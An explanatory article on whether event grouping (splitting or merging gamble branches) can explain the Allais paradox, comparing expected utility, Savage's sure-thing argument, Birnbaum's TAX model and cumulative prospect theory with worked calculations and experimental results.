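# Can event grouping explain the Allais paradox?

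## What is the Allais paradox?

The Allais paradox is a pair of patterns in how people choose between gambles. Both contradict expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of how to choose between gambles with known probabilities. The French economist Maurice Allais presented them in 1952 and 1953. In the first pattern, the common-consequence effect, people's preference between two gambles changes when an outcome that both gambles share, with the same probability, is replaced in both by another outcome. In the second, the common-ratio effect, the preference changes when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Many writers use the name "Allais paradox" only for the first pattern.

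Economists and psychologists have explained the first pattern in many ways. One family of explanations is based on grouping, the idea that a person can judge the same gamble differently depending on which of its possible outcomes they group together. To evaluate these explanations, we need to know exactly what the choices contradict.

### Expected utility and independence

A gamble, for present purposes, is a list of prizes with a probability attached to each. Expected utility theory gives every person a utility function u, which assigns a number to each prize. The value of a gamble to that person is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

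U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The person prefers whichever gamble has the higher U. The theory puts almost no restrictions on the shape of u. Someone may care far more about a first million than about a second or third, and so take $1 million for sure over a 50% chance of $3 million, although the gamble pays more on average. Expected utility theory is consistent with this ordinary caution.

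In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive the formula from conditions on preferences. In the version that Mongin (2018), in *The Allais paradox*, uses, there are three: a person can rank all gambles in a consistent order, the ranking is continuous (a technical condition that rules out sudden jumps), and the ranking satisfies independence. Independence is the condition at stake here. Take any two gambles p and q, any third gamble r, and a probability α strictly between 0 and 1:

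p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r

In words, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to one between coffee and water. Water is equally likely either way, so it gives no reason to switch.

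### The high pair and the low pair

Allais used prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. Later writers usually put the problem in dollars:

| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| High pair | $1 million for sure | 89%: $1 million; 10%: $5 million; 1%: nothing |
| Low pair | 11%: $1 million; 89%: nothing | 10%: $5 million; 90%: nothing |

("Safe" is only a label in the low pair, where the safe option usually pays nothing.)

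Many people choose the safe option in the high pair and the risky option in the low pair. This pattern appears or disappears depending on the size of the prizes and how experimenters present them, and Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko call it fragile in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*. In the high pair, a chance at $5 million seems poor compensation for even a small risk of getting nothing. In the low pair, 11% and 10% seem much the same, so people choose the bigger prize.

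Now write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing safe in the high pair means

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

and taking 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Choosing risky in the low pair means

0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0) < 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0)

and taking 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) < 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

So 0.11u(1) would have to be both larger and smaller than the same number, which is impossible for any utility function, however cautious or greedy the person.

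A numerical example illustrates the constraint. The scale of utility is arbitrary, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(5) = 1. The better option in both pairs then depends on whether u(1) is above or below 10/11, or about 0.909. If u(1) is 0.95, the safer option in the high pair is worth 0.95 and the riskier one 0.9455. In the low pair, the values are 0.1045 and 0.10. The safer option is better in both pairs by the same margin, 0.0045. If u(1) is 0.80, the riskier option is better in both pairs, by 0.012.

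Expected utility allows two of the four possible pairs of answers, safe–safe and risky–risky, and rules out safe–risky and risky–safe. Mongin notes that people who violate expected utility in Allais's problem mostly choose safe–risky.

The algebra convicts the theory as a whole. Getting from there to independence in particular takes one more step. Let L be a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. An 11% chance of playing L amounts to a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of $0. Both pairs now take the same form:

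| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| High pair | 11%: $1 million; 89%: $1 million | 11%: L; 89%: $1 million |
| Low pair | 11%: $1 million; 89%: $0 | 11%: L; 89%: $0 |

The two options in each row share an identical 89% part, the "common consequence" that gives the effect its name. Changing that part from $1 million to $0 turns the high pair into the low pair. Under independence, this change should not affect the choice, so a person should choose safe in both pairs if they prefer $1 million to L, and risky in both if they prefer L.

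### The common-ratio pattern

The usual example of the second pattern has smaller prizes. A person chooses first between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. People typically take the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second.

Both probabilities in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first. With u(0) set to 0, the first answer implies u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000). The second implies 0.25u(3,000) < 0.20u(4,000), and multiplying by four gives u(3,000) < 0.80u(4,000), so the two answers contradict each other, as before.

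The link with independence is more direct here. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) explains that each gamble in the second choice is a one-quarter chance of playing its counterpart in the first, mixed with a three-quarters chance of nothing. The "third gamble" r is a certain zero, and α is one quarter. Any number of examples can be made by pairing a smaller prize at a higher probability with a larger prize at a lower one, then scaling both probabilities down by the same factor.

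### Allais's argument and Savage's tickets

Allais meant the paradox as an argument about "the rational man", as opposed to "the real man", though most textbooks present it as evidence that people do not behave as expected utility theory predicts. Mongin traces it to a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, where the dispute was over whether a rational person ought to follow the theory. Hardly anyone there but the American economist Milton Friedman was prepared to defend it as a description of behaviour. Allais offered reasons for the choices the theory forbids. A very prudent person can sensibly insist on a large sum when it is certain, and take more risk when nothing on offer is certain. And 11 chances in 100 of winning a fortune may mean something different depending on whether the other 89 chances bring the same fortune or nothing. Mongin judges that these reasons can defend the choices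 against the charge of irrationality, but do not by themselves show that obeying expected utility is irrational. Mongin dates the reading of the paradox as a purely empirical refutation to the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979.

The American statistician Leonard Savage was at the same conference, presenting an axiomatic theory of rational choice. According to *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020), Allais put the two choices to Savage over lunch, and Savage chose the safe option in the first and the risky option in the second. These answers violated the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's own axioms. Savage introduces the principle in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans were to win the next election, and would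 also buy it if the Democrats were to win. The businessman should therefore buy without waiting for the result.

The formal version compares four options, while the businessman has only two. It requires that if two options give the same result when an event does not happen, the preference between them does not depend on what that shared result is. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates this more cleanly with a race between three horses. Someone who prefers a bet paying $100 if horse A wins to one paying $100 if horse B wins should keep that preference when both bets also pay $100 if horse C wins.

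Savage applied the principle to Allais's gambles by imagining a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. With the prizes used here (Savage's were half as large), the lottery looks like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pair, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| High pair, risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Low pair, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
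| Low pair, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Within either pair, both options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so only tickets 1 to 11 matter to the choice. On those tickets, the high pair and the low pair are identical. Both choices therefore depend on whether one would give up a certain $1 million for a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Savage would not, so he switched to the safer option in the low pair, writing "I have corrected an error".

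Savage compared the mistake to one that car buyers make. Someone spending more than $2,000 on a car adds a radio for $93.85 because the difference looks trifling, then realises they would never pay that much for a radio if they already owned the car. On this view, people misjudge the low pair because 10% and 11% look alike next to the much larger chance of losing. Savage accepted that the argument might not persuade everyone, and held that anyone who still wants the forbidden pair after careful thought must abandon or modify the principle. Dietrich and colleagues think a person can coherently use this reasoning to correct what they themselves see as a mistake, but deny that it entitles behavioural scientists to diagnose such mistakes in other people.

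Another objection is technical. The economist Ole Hagen raised it in 1972, and Mongin endorses it. Allais specified probabilities but did not mention tickets. The ten $5 million tickets in the low pair's risky option could equally well be numbers 91–100 instead of 2–11. Every prize would keep its probability, but removing the tickets on which each pair's options agree would no longer reduce the two pairs to the same problem. Hagen therefore argued that Savage had picked the one convenient layout.

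How much this matters depends on the chooser. A person who cares only about the chance of each prize must regard Hagen's layout and Savage's as equally good, and may as well reason with Savage's. For that person the sure-thing principle has the same implications as independence, which is why Pawitan and Lee treat the two as equivalent when the probabilities are known. A person who also cares about which prizes fall on the same tickets can reject Savage's layout and so avoid the argument based on it. Even with such a layout in front of them, some people still choose safe and then risky.

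### Two senses of event grouping

Savage's table also changes what the chooser sees. The high pair's safe option is usually shown as a single line, "$1 million for sure", but the table gives it three entries of $1 million each. Psychologists call each line of a gamble, a probability and its prize, a branch. A merged display puts all the chances of the same prize into one branch, and a split display spreads them over several. Coalescing is the assumption that combining branches with the same prize, by adding their probabilities, doesn't change the gamble's value. The working paper *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form* tests the psychologist Michael Birnbaum's theory that the common-consequence effect comes from failures of coalescing.

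The risky option in the low pair can be written in merged form as "10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of $0" or in split form as "10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of $0, 89% chance of $0". These are the same gamble, so a person who finds one version more attractive than the other violates coalescing. The usual wording of Allais's problem merges branches in two of the four gambles. It combines the 11% and 89% branches into a sure $1 million in the high pair, and the 1% and 89% branches into a 90% chance of $0 in the low pair. The case against independence relies on treating "$1 million for sure" as equivalent to "11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of $1 million", and this step long went unquestioned.

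This is event grouping in its first sense, which means combining events that lead to the same prize. An experimenter can group or separate the events in the written problem, and a reader may also group them mentally.

In its second sense, event grouping puts together events that lead to different prizes because they are all unlikely. Chan and Toyoizumi (2021), in *An economic decision-making model of anticipated surprise with dynamic expectation*, suggest that people may imagine a gamble in stages when some of its outcomes are much more likely than others. In the risky option of the high pair, the likely outcome is $1 million, at 89%. A person might first group the other two outcomes into a single event, "something other than $1 million happens", with a probability of 11%, and only then consider what that event contains, which is a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.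 This second stage is the gamble L from the independence argument. The $5 million and the $0 remain separate prizes, so nothing has merged in the first sense, and all three lines on the page can stay as they were.

Expected utility gives a gamble the same value however a person groups its events. Splitting the sure $1 million into chances of 0.11 and 0.89 gives 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(1), which equals u(1). Grouping the $5 million and $0 outcomes of the risky gamble gives 0.89u(1) + 0.11 × [(10/11)u(5) + (1/11)u(0)], which equals 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0). So grouping can explain the paradox only if people value gambles by a rule that gives different values for different groupings.

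## What has to fail for the common-consequence effect to appear?

Under a rule that violates coalescing, merging or splitting branches changes what a gamble is worth. The common-consequence effect does not on its own show that people use such a rule, because Allais's problem relies on several assumptions and a failure of any of them could produce the effect. Birnbaum separated these assumptions in 2004 and names them in *Behavioral Models of Decision Making Under Risk* (2018) as transitivity, coalescing and restricted branch independence. Expected utility implies all three. Anyone who shows the effect, other than by a slip, violates at least one of them.

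### The three assumptions

A gamble is a list of prizes and their probabilities, so ($40, 0.2; $2, 0.8) is a 20% chance of $40 and an 80% chance of $2. A ≻ B means the person prefers A to B, and A ~ B means the person finds them equally good.

Transitivity, the most familiar assumption, says that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. It also says that if A ≻ B and the person finds A′ exactly as good as A, then A′ ≻ B. We can therefore replace a gamble with an equally good one without changing the preference.

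Coalescing supplies the equally good gambles. For a gamble with two branches that lead to its best prize x, or two that lead to its worst prize z, it requires

(x, p; x, q; z, r) ~ (x, p + q; z, r)

(x, p; z, q; z, r) ~ (x, p; z, q + r)

Restricted branch independence concerns two gambles with the same number of branches and the same probabilities on them. If both gambles pay z on one branch, then z can change to any other prize z′ in both without altering the preference:

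(x, p; y, q; z, r) ≻ (x′, p; y′, q; z, r) exactly when (x, p; y, q; z′, r) ≻ (x′, p; y′, q; z′, r)

The word "restricted" refers to the condition that the branches match. Restricted branch independence closely resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, but Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, point out that it is weaker, partly because it does not presuppose coalescing. The difference matters in Allais's problem, where "$1 million for sure" has one branch and the risky option has three, so restricted branch independence does not apply to that choice until someone splits the sure million into matching branches.

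Economists traditionally describe a gamble only by the probability of each prize. The split and merged versions of a gamble are identical in that notation, so coalescing holds without a separate assumption.

### The proof, line by line

*Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form* proves the result with two choices between urns of 100 marbles, each marble carrying a prize. It helps to name the choices by the prize that both options share on 80 marbles:

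| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| $2 pair | 20 marbles: $40; 80 marbles: $2 | 10 marbles: $98; 90 marbles: $2 |
| $98 pair | 80 marbles: $98; 20 marbles: $40 | 90 marbles: $98; 10 marbles: $2 |

Under expected utility, both choices depend on whether 0.2u(40) is greater than 0.1u(98) + 0.1u(2), so a person should choose the safe option both times or the risky option both times. Many people instead choose the risky option in the $2 pair and the safe option in the $98 pair, the same switch that Allais's low and high pairs produce.

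Now suppose someone prefers the safe option in the $2 pair. Their preference in the $98 pair follows in five steps:

| Line | Preferred urn (marbles at each prize) | Other urn | Why the preference holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 at $40, 80 at $2 | 10 at $98, 90 at $2 | This is the starting preference. |
| 2 | 10 at $40, 10 at $40, 80 at $2 | 10 at $98, 90 at $2 | By coalescing, splitting the 20% chance of $40 leaves the safe option as good as before. By transitivity, the split version can take its place. |
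| 3 | 10 at $40, 10 at $40, 80 at $2 | 10 at $98, 10 at $2, 80 at $2 | Coalescing and transitivity again, this time for the 90% chance of $2 in the risky option. |
| 4 | 80 at $98, 10 at $40, 10 at $40 | 80 at $98, 10 at $98, 10 at $2 | The two gambles in line 3 have matching branches and share an 80% chance of $2. Restricted branch independence lets us change that $2 to $98 in both. |
| 5 | 80 at $98, 20 at $40 | 80 at $98, 10 at $98, 10 at $2 | Coalescing and transitivity merge the two chances of $40. |
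| 6 | 80 at $98, 20 at $40 | 90 at $98, 10 at $2 | Coalescing and transitivity merge the two chances of $98, which leaves the $98 pair as first worded. |

Every step also works with the preference reversed, so someone who prefers the risky option in line 1 must also prefer it in line 6. The common switch from risky to safe can therefore occur only if one of the assumptions fails at some step.

Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom (2008) give the general proof for any three prizes in *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability*. With Allais's prizes, one starts from the low pair, splits the safe option's 11% chance of $1 million into 10% and 1%, and splits the risky option's 90% chance of $0 into 1% and 89%. One then changes the shared 89% branch from $0 to $1 million. Merging the safe option's three identical branches gives the sure $1 million, and the risky option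 needs no merging.

Allais raised the shared prize from the lowest of the three prizes to the middle one, while the marble example raises it from the lowest to the highest. Doing the same with Allais's gambles gives a third pair, a choice between an 89% chance of $5 million with an 11% chance of $1 million, and a 99% chance of $5 million with a 1% chance of nothing. Expected utility requires the same choice in this pair as in the other two.

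### Why the usual test cannot locate the failure

An ordinary Allais experiment measures preferences only at lines 1 and 6. If the preference has reversed between them, it could have reversed when the branches split, when the shared prize changed, or when the branches merged again. Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom call this design a confounded test of coalescing and restricted branch independence. Consistent answers are just as hard to interpret, because a person could violate both assumptions in ways that cancel out.

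The remedy is to ask about lines 3 and 4 as well. These are the same two choices in canonical split form, which means that the two gambles' branches, ranked by prize, have equal probabilities, with no more branches than this requires. The second condition is needed because there is only one way to merge a gamble fully but many ways to split it, as Birnbaum (2004) notes in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*. For instance, one could split the $2 pair into ($40, 0.2; $2, 0.1; $2, 0.7) against ($98, 0.05; $98, 0.05; $2, 0.9). Each gamble then has three branches, but their probabilities don't match, so there is no common branch to change.

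If preferences are transitive, comparing the four choices tests coalescing and restricted branch independence separately. For both the $2 pair and the $98 pair, the merged and split versions differ only by coalescing. The two split choices differ only in the shared prize, so a systematic switch between them violates restricted branch independence.

Savage put Allais's choices into this form in his ticket table. Taken at face value, his change of answer in the low pair therefore violates coalescing.

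Birnbaum, Schmidt and Schneider (2010), in *Testing Independence Conditions in the Presence of Errors and Splitting Effects*, point out that how a gamble splits depends on the gamble it is compared with. The 20% chance of $40 splits into 10% and 10% when the alternative is a 10% chance of $98, but into 5% and 15% when the alternative is a 5% chance of $98. If splitting affects value, the gamble no longer has the same value in every choice, and preferences could become intransitive. They see this as a difficulty for the view that the split form is the right way to pose the question and that theories of choice need only explain what people do there.

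Some theories give up transitivity. One is regret theory, in which people compare what they would get with what they would have got from the other option. Birnbaum's 2018 review finds no convincing evidence for the particular cycles that such theories predict. The main contenders all keep transitivity and differ on coalescing and restricted branch independence.

### What each theory allows to fail

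Four theories cover the four possible combinations:

| Theory | Coalescing | Restricted branch independence | Prediction for the split form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Holds | Holds | Same option in both pairs, as in the merged form |
| Cumulative prospect theory | Holds | Can fail | Same choices as in the merged form, so the effect remains |
| Original prospect theory, without its editing rules | Can fail | Holds | Same option in both pairs, so the effect disappears |
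| TAX model | Can fail | Can fail | With its usual parameters, the effect reverses: safe in the $2 pair, risky in the $98 pair |

Cumulative prospect theory (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) gives each branch a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that branch's prize. When a branch splits, the weights of the pieces add up to the weight of the whole. In an example from Birnbaum (2004), two separate 10% chances of $100 get weights of 0.186 and 0.075, and a single 20% chance gets 0.261. Birnbaum and Navarrete prove that this holds for any weighting function, so no choice of parameters lets the theory explain a difference between the split and merged forms.

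The theory therefore has to attribute the common-consequence effect entirely to the step from line 3 to line 4. Even there, it allows a reversal only if the new shared prize ranks differently among the prizes. Changing the shared prize from $1 to $2 in the split $2 pair would leave it ranked lowest in both gambles, so the preference would have to stay the same. Changing it to $98 makes it the highest prize.

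Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory (1979) bases each branch's weight on its own probability. A shared branch therefore adds the same amount to both gambles, whatever its prize, and doesn't affect the comparison, so restricted branch independence holds. But the weight of a 20% chance can differ from the total weight of two 10% chances, and this difference can produce the common-consequence effect.

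The qualification about editing rules matters because Kahneman and Tversky also supposed that people simplify gambles before valuing them. The combination rule merges branches that have the same prize, which restores coalescing. The cancellation rule deletes whatever the two options have in common, which secures restricted branch independence. If people apply both rules, original prospect theory behaves like expected utility in Allais's problem and predicts no common-consequence effect. Cumulative prospect theory also fails to explain the effect if people cancel shared branches first. So the editing rules cannot serve as a general defence against awkward results in the split form, because if people always applied them, there would be no common-consequence effect.

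In Birnbaum's TAX ("transfer of attention exchange") model, a branch's weight depends on its probability and the rank of its prize, and better branches pass part of their weight to worse ones. Splitting a gamble's best branch makes the gamble more attractive, and splitting its worst branch makes it less attractive.

In line 2 of the proof, splitting the $40 branch improves the safe option because $40 is its best prize. In line 3, splitting the $2 branch makes the risky option worse. By line 5, $40 has become the safe option's worst prize, so merging its two branches improves that option. In line 6, merging the two chances of $98 makes the risky option worse. All four changes favour the safe option, so TAX could produce the switch from risky to safe even if restricted branch independence held. TAX violates this property, but with the usual parameters the violation makes the effect smaller.

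Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom calculated what the marble gambles are worth under TAX and cumulative prospect theory, using parameter values from earlier research. Each entry is the sure sum, in dollars, that the theory treats as equal in value to the gamble:

| | TAX: safe | TAX: risky | Cumulative prospect theory: safe | Cumulative prospect theory: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 pair, merged | 9.0 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 16.9 |
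| $2 pair, split | 11.1 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 16.9 |
| $98 pair, split | 59.8 | 62.6 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| $98 pair, merged | 68.0 | 54.7 | 74.5 | 67.6 |

In the merged form, both theories predict the risky choice in the $2 pair and the safe choice in the $98 pair, so decades of ordinary Allais experiments could not distinguish between them. In the split form, their predictions differ for both choices.

The TAX margins in the split form are small, though, at $1.50 and $2.80, against $4.30 and $13.30 in the merged form. A modest change in parameters could eliminate the predicted reversal. If the model transfers no weight between branches, restricted branch independence holds and TAX makes the same prediction as original prospect theory. An effect that merely vanished in the split form would therefore count against cumulative prospect theory without distinguishing between TAX and original prospect theory.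 A clear reversal would be harder for either version of prospect theory to explain. Original prospect theory does not allow one when applied without its editing rules. Cumulative prospect theory could predict one in the split form only by also predicting it in the merged form, where people usually show the ordinary effect.

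## How does probability weighting explain the effect without grouping?

Cumulative prospect theory gives the merged and split versions of a gamble the same value, and it still predicts the common-consequence effect. It explains the effect by people's uneven response to probability. In Allais's high pair, choosing the risky option lowers the chance of winning something from 100% to 99%. In the low pair, it lowers that chance from 11% to 10%. If the first drop feels much larger than the second, a person can sensibly refuse the risky option in the high pair and choose it in the low pair, however the outcomes are grouped.

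### The weighting curve

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe this uneven response with a weighting function, w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. They derive its shape from diminishing sensitivity, the principle that a change in probability matters more the closer it is to impossibility or certainty. The curve is therefore steep at both ends and shallow in the middle, a shape known as inverse-S. It overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones.

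To measure the curve, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums over three one-hour sessions, then used the choices to estimate each gamble's cash value. For the median student, a 1% chance of $200 was worth $10 and a 99% chance of $200 was worth $188, so the last percentage point before certainty was worth $12. The forty points between a 10% and a 50% chance were worth $56, or an average of $1.40 each.

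They summarised the data with a one-parameter formula:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, w(p) equals p and there is no weighting. The median estimate for gains was 0.61. In place of utility the theory has a value function, v, which measures gains and losses from a person's current position. For gains they used v(x) = x^0.88, a gently bending curve. With γ at 0.61, the probabilities that matter for the Allais problems get these weights:

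| Probability | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.186 | 0.195 | 0.334 | 0.339 | 0.912 | 1 |

The formula's weight for 0.99 seems too low. Tversky and Kahneman vouch for the formula only between 0.05 and 0.95, and the students' valuation of a 99% chance implies a weight nearer 0.95. Even with that higher weight, the drop in weight from certainty to 0.99 is much larger than the drop from 0.34 to 0.33.

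### The cumulative rule

Valuing a gamble with several prizes requires a rule in addition to the curve for single probabilities. The economist John Quiggin proposed this rule in 1982, in what became rank-dependent utility. Tversky and Kahneman adopted it, applying it separately to gains and losses. Their theory and Quiggin's are the same for gambles that only involve gains, like all of those here.

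The rule starts from the best prize, which gets the weight of its own probability. Each lower prize gets the weight of the chance of doing at least that well, minus the weight of the chance of doing strictly better. For prizes x > y > z with probabilities p, q and r:

V = w(p)v(x) + [w(p + q) − w(p)]v(y) + [1 − w(p + q)]v(z)

The weight on y therefore depends on its rank among the prizes as well as its probability. Original prospect theory leaves out rank, so it could assign a gamble a higher value after one of its prizes was reduced.

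Rank dependence is also the reason that splitting changes nothing. Suppose a gamble pays y on a branch with probability q + s, and something better with probability p. The branch's weight is w(p + q + s) − w(p). Split it into two branches with probabilities q and s, and their weights add up to

[w(p + q) − w(p)] + [w(p + q + s) − w(p + q)]

The two w(p + q) terms cancel, leaving the original weight. Glöckner, Renerte and Schmidt (2020) give the full proof in *Violations of coalescing in parametric utility measurement*.

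### Two worked examples

Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) used a version of Allais's problem with modest prizes. The first choice is between 2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. In the 1979 data, 82% took the sure 2,400 in the first choice and 83% took the 33% chance of 2,500 in the second (Kellen, Steiner and colleagues, *Modeling choice paradoxes under risk*, 2020). A later replication asked more than 4,000 people in 19 countries the 1979 questions, with updated amounts, and found the same tendencies on 16 of 17 questions (IPS News, *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test*, 2020).

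Set the value of a sure 2,400 at 1. With an exponent of 0.88, 2,500 is then worth 1.037. In the first choice the risky option comes to

0.334 × 1.037 + (0.912 − 0.334) × 1 = 0.924

which is less than 1, so the theory predicts the safe choice. In the second choice the risky option is worth 0.334 × 1.037 = 0.346 and the safe option 0.339, so the prediction flips to risky. The 1% chance of nothing accounts for the change. In the first choice it has a weight of 0.088, almost nine times its probability, and the extra 100 is far too small to make up for it. In the second choice the same percentage point costs 0.005.

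Allais's own prizes are harder for the theory. If $1 million is worth 1, an exponent of 0.88 makes $5 million worth 4.12. The risky option in the high pair then comes to

0.186 × 4.12 + (0.912 − 0.186) × 1 = 1.49

against 1 for the safe option. In the low pair it is worth 0.77 against 0.20. So with the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the theory predicts the risky choice in both of Allais's pairs, and no paradox.

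Probability weighting can still explain the effect if value flattens out faster at high stakes. With the same weights, a person shows the effect whenever $5 million is worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million. An exponent of 0.2, for example, makes the ratio 1.38. The riskier option is then worth 0.98 against 1 for the safer option in the high pair, and 0.257 against 0.195 in the low pair.

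With γ at 0.61, no single power function produces the effect in both problems, because Allais's problem needs an exponent below about 0.24 and the 2,400 problem needs one above about 0.38. This is not a serious problem for probability weighting, since the students' gambles went no higher than $400 and the value people place on money need not curve at the same rate among millions. Expected utility needs even stronger curvature to explain the safe choice in the high pair, where $5 million must be worth less than 1.1 times as much as $1 million. The weighting curve therefore makes the effect possible, but whether a particular person shows it depends on the prizes and on how that person values them.

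### What the curve must look like

It is possible to separate the two contributions. Let the risky option in the high pair offer a probability p of a large prize x, a probability q of nothing, and the smaller prize y otherwise. Choosing safe in the high pair means

v(y) > w(p)v(x) + [w(1 − q) − w(p)]v(y)

and choosing risky in the low pair means

w(p)v(x) > w(p + q)v(y)

The second line says that w(p)v(x) is larger than w(p + q)v(y), so the first line must still hold if we put the smaller quantity in its place. Dividing by v(y) and rearranging gives

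1 − w(1 − q) > w(p + q) − w(p)

The condition no longer involves the value function, only the weighting curve. Lowering a probability from 1 to 1 − q must reduce its weight by more than lowering it from p + q to p. The reductions are 0.088 and 0.005 in the 2,400 problem and 0.088 and 0.009 in Allais's problem, so both problems satisfy the condition. If w(p) = p, both reductions equal q, so the condition fails and the model reduces to expected utility.

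Tversky and Kahneman derived this condition from a demonstration that used no numerical probabilities. They offered 156 money managers prizes that depended on how far the Dow Jones index would move by the next day. In the first problem, 68% took a sure $25,000 over a gamble on $75,000. In the second, where the shared outcome was changed to nothing, 77% chose the gamble on $75,000, and 53% made both of these choices. Arithmetic with 10% and 11% cannot have produced this result, but the weighting account extends to it by giving weights to events directly.

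The condition compares the curve's steepness at only two places, but shifting the shared probability a little at a time reveals more of the curve's shape. Moving a small part of that probability from nothing to y in both options helps the safe option where the curve is convex (getting steeper) and the risky option where it is concave (levelling off). *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* (1996) tests this idea with "ladders" of questions that differ only in a common consequence, so the results do not depend on any assumption about the value function. In these tests, the curve was concave up to a probability of about 0.40 and convex after that. Small shifts near the bottom should therefore push people towards risk, the reverse of Allais's pattern.

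Wu and Gonzalez (1998), in *Common Consequence Conditions in Decision Making under Risk*, extended the approach to three kinds of shift in the shared probability: horizontal, vertical and diagonal moves in a diagram of all gambles over three prizes. In the usual diagram, these shift probability from the worst prize to the middle one (Allais's case), from the middle prize to the best, and from the worst to the best (the marble problem). The condition for each shift is necessary and sufficient for a particular property of the weighting curve's curvature. They also found that any nonlinear curve implies a region of gambles in which people become more cautious as the gambles improve in one direction and less cautious as they improve in another. No weighting curve can produce Allais's pattern everywhere, so the theory is easier to test than its flexible formula might suggest.

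### Estimating the curve from split gambles

Splitting makes no difference under the cumulative rule, so the curve estimated from split gambles should match the one estimated from merged gambles. Glöckner, Renerte and Schmidt checked this with data from an experiment at the University of Kiel. The 54 students chose between a safer and a riskier gamble in 28 pairs, 14 in split form and the same 14 in merged form. Each student went through all the pairs four times, which gave 6,048 choices in total, and one randomly chosen pair was played for real money.

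The analysis fitted several weighting formulas to each half of the data. The simplest of the best-fitting ones, from the psychologist Drazen Prelec, is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), which again reduces to w(p) = p when γ is 1. Glöckner and colleagues compared models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls with closer fit and rises with extra parameters. A gap of more than 10 points is strong evidence for the model with the lower score.

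| | Merged gambles | Split gambles |
|---|---|---|
| γ, one-parameter formula | 0.840 | 0.998 |
| γ, two-parameter formula | 0.808 | 1.034 |
| Exponent of the utility function, one-parameter formula | 0.654 | 0.651 |
| Score for expected utility | 3,870 | 3,816 |
| Lead of weighting models over expected utility | 88 to 181 points | 12 to 37 points |

With the one-parameter formula, the probability weighting disappeared in split form while the utility function stayed the same. The two-parameter formula gives a less clear result, because its second parameter, which sets the height of the curve, was implausibly high for both forms and may be trading off against the utility function. Every weighting model still outperformed expected utility on the split choices, though by much less. The advantage vanished completely only in a subset of 16 comparable pairs, where the best and worst branches had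 both been split.

Applying the one-parameter estimates to the 2,400 problem shows how much the difference matters. The merged estimates predict the common-consequence effect, with a value of 0.988 for the risky option against 1 for the safe option in the first choice, and 0.3451 against 0.3445 in the second. The split estimates predict the safe option both times, with 0.999 against 1 and 0.3390 against 0.3401. The margins are tiny, and this is an extrapolation because the Kiel gambles included no sure prizes.

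That absence is the main weakness of the study as evidence about Allais's problem, since weighting is usually strongest close to certainty. The larger prizes and their probabilities were also similar within each pair, and there were no losses. Within those limits, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a person's weighting curve is a stable trait. The same students, given the same prizes and probabilities, appeared to have a curved weighting function in one format and a nearly straight one in the other. Glöckner and colleagues conclude that weighting is "not an ingrained feature" and attribute it to difficulty in processing the merged form. The standard estimate of 0.61 comes from merged two-outcome gambles, so it may describe how people respond to that format.

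Peter Wakker, a leading defender of cumulative prospect theory, does not deny that splitting matters. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (2023), he replies that splitting effects violate "every transitive and monotonic economic theory", so they don't count against cumulative prospect theory in particular. If splitting a branch makes a gamble noticeably more attractive, one could split it, take a cent off each piece, and people would prefer a gamble that is plainly worse. Few economists want a theory that allows this. Wakker also quotes Tversky and Kahneman, who suspected in 1992 that weights "may be sensitive to the formulation of the prospects" but doubted that a theory covering this would be worth its complexity.

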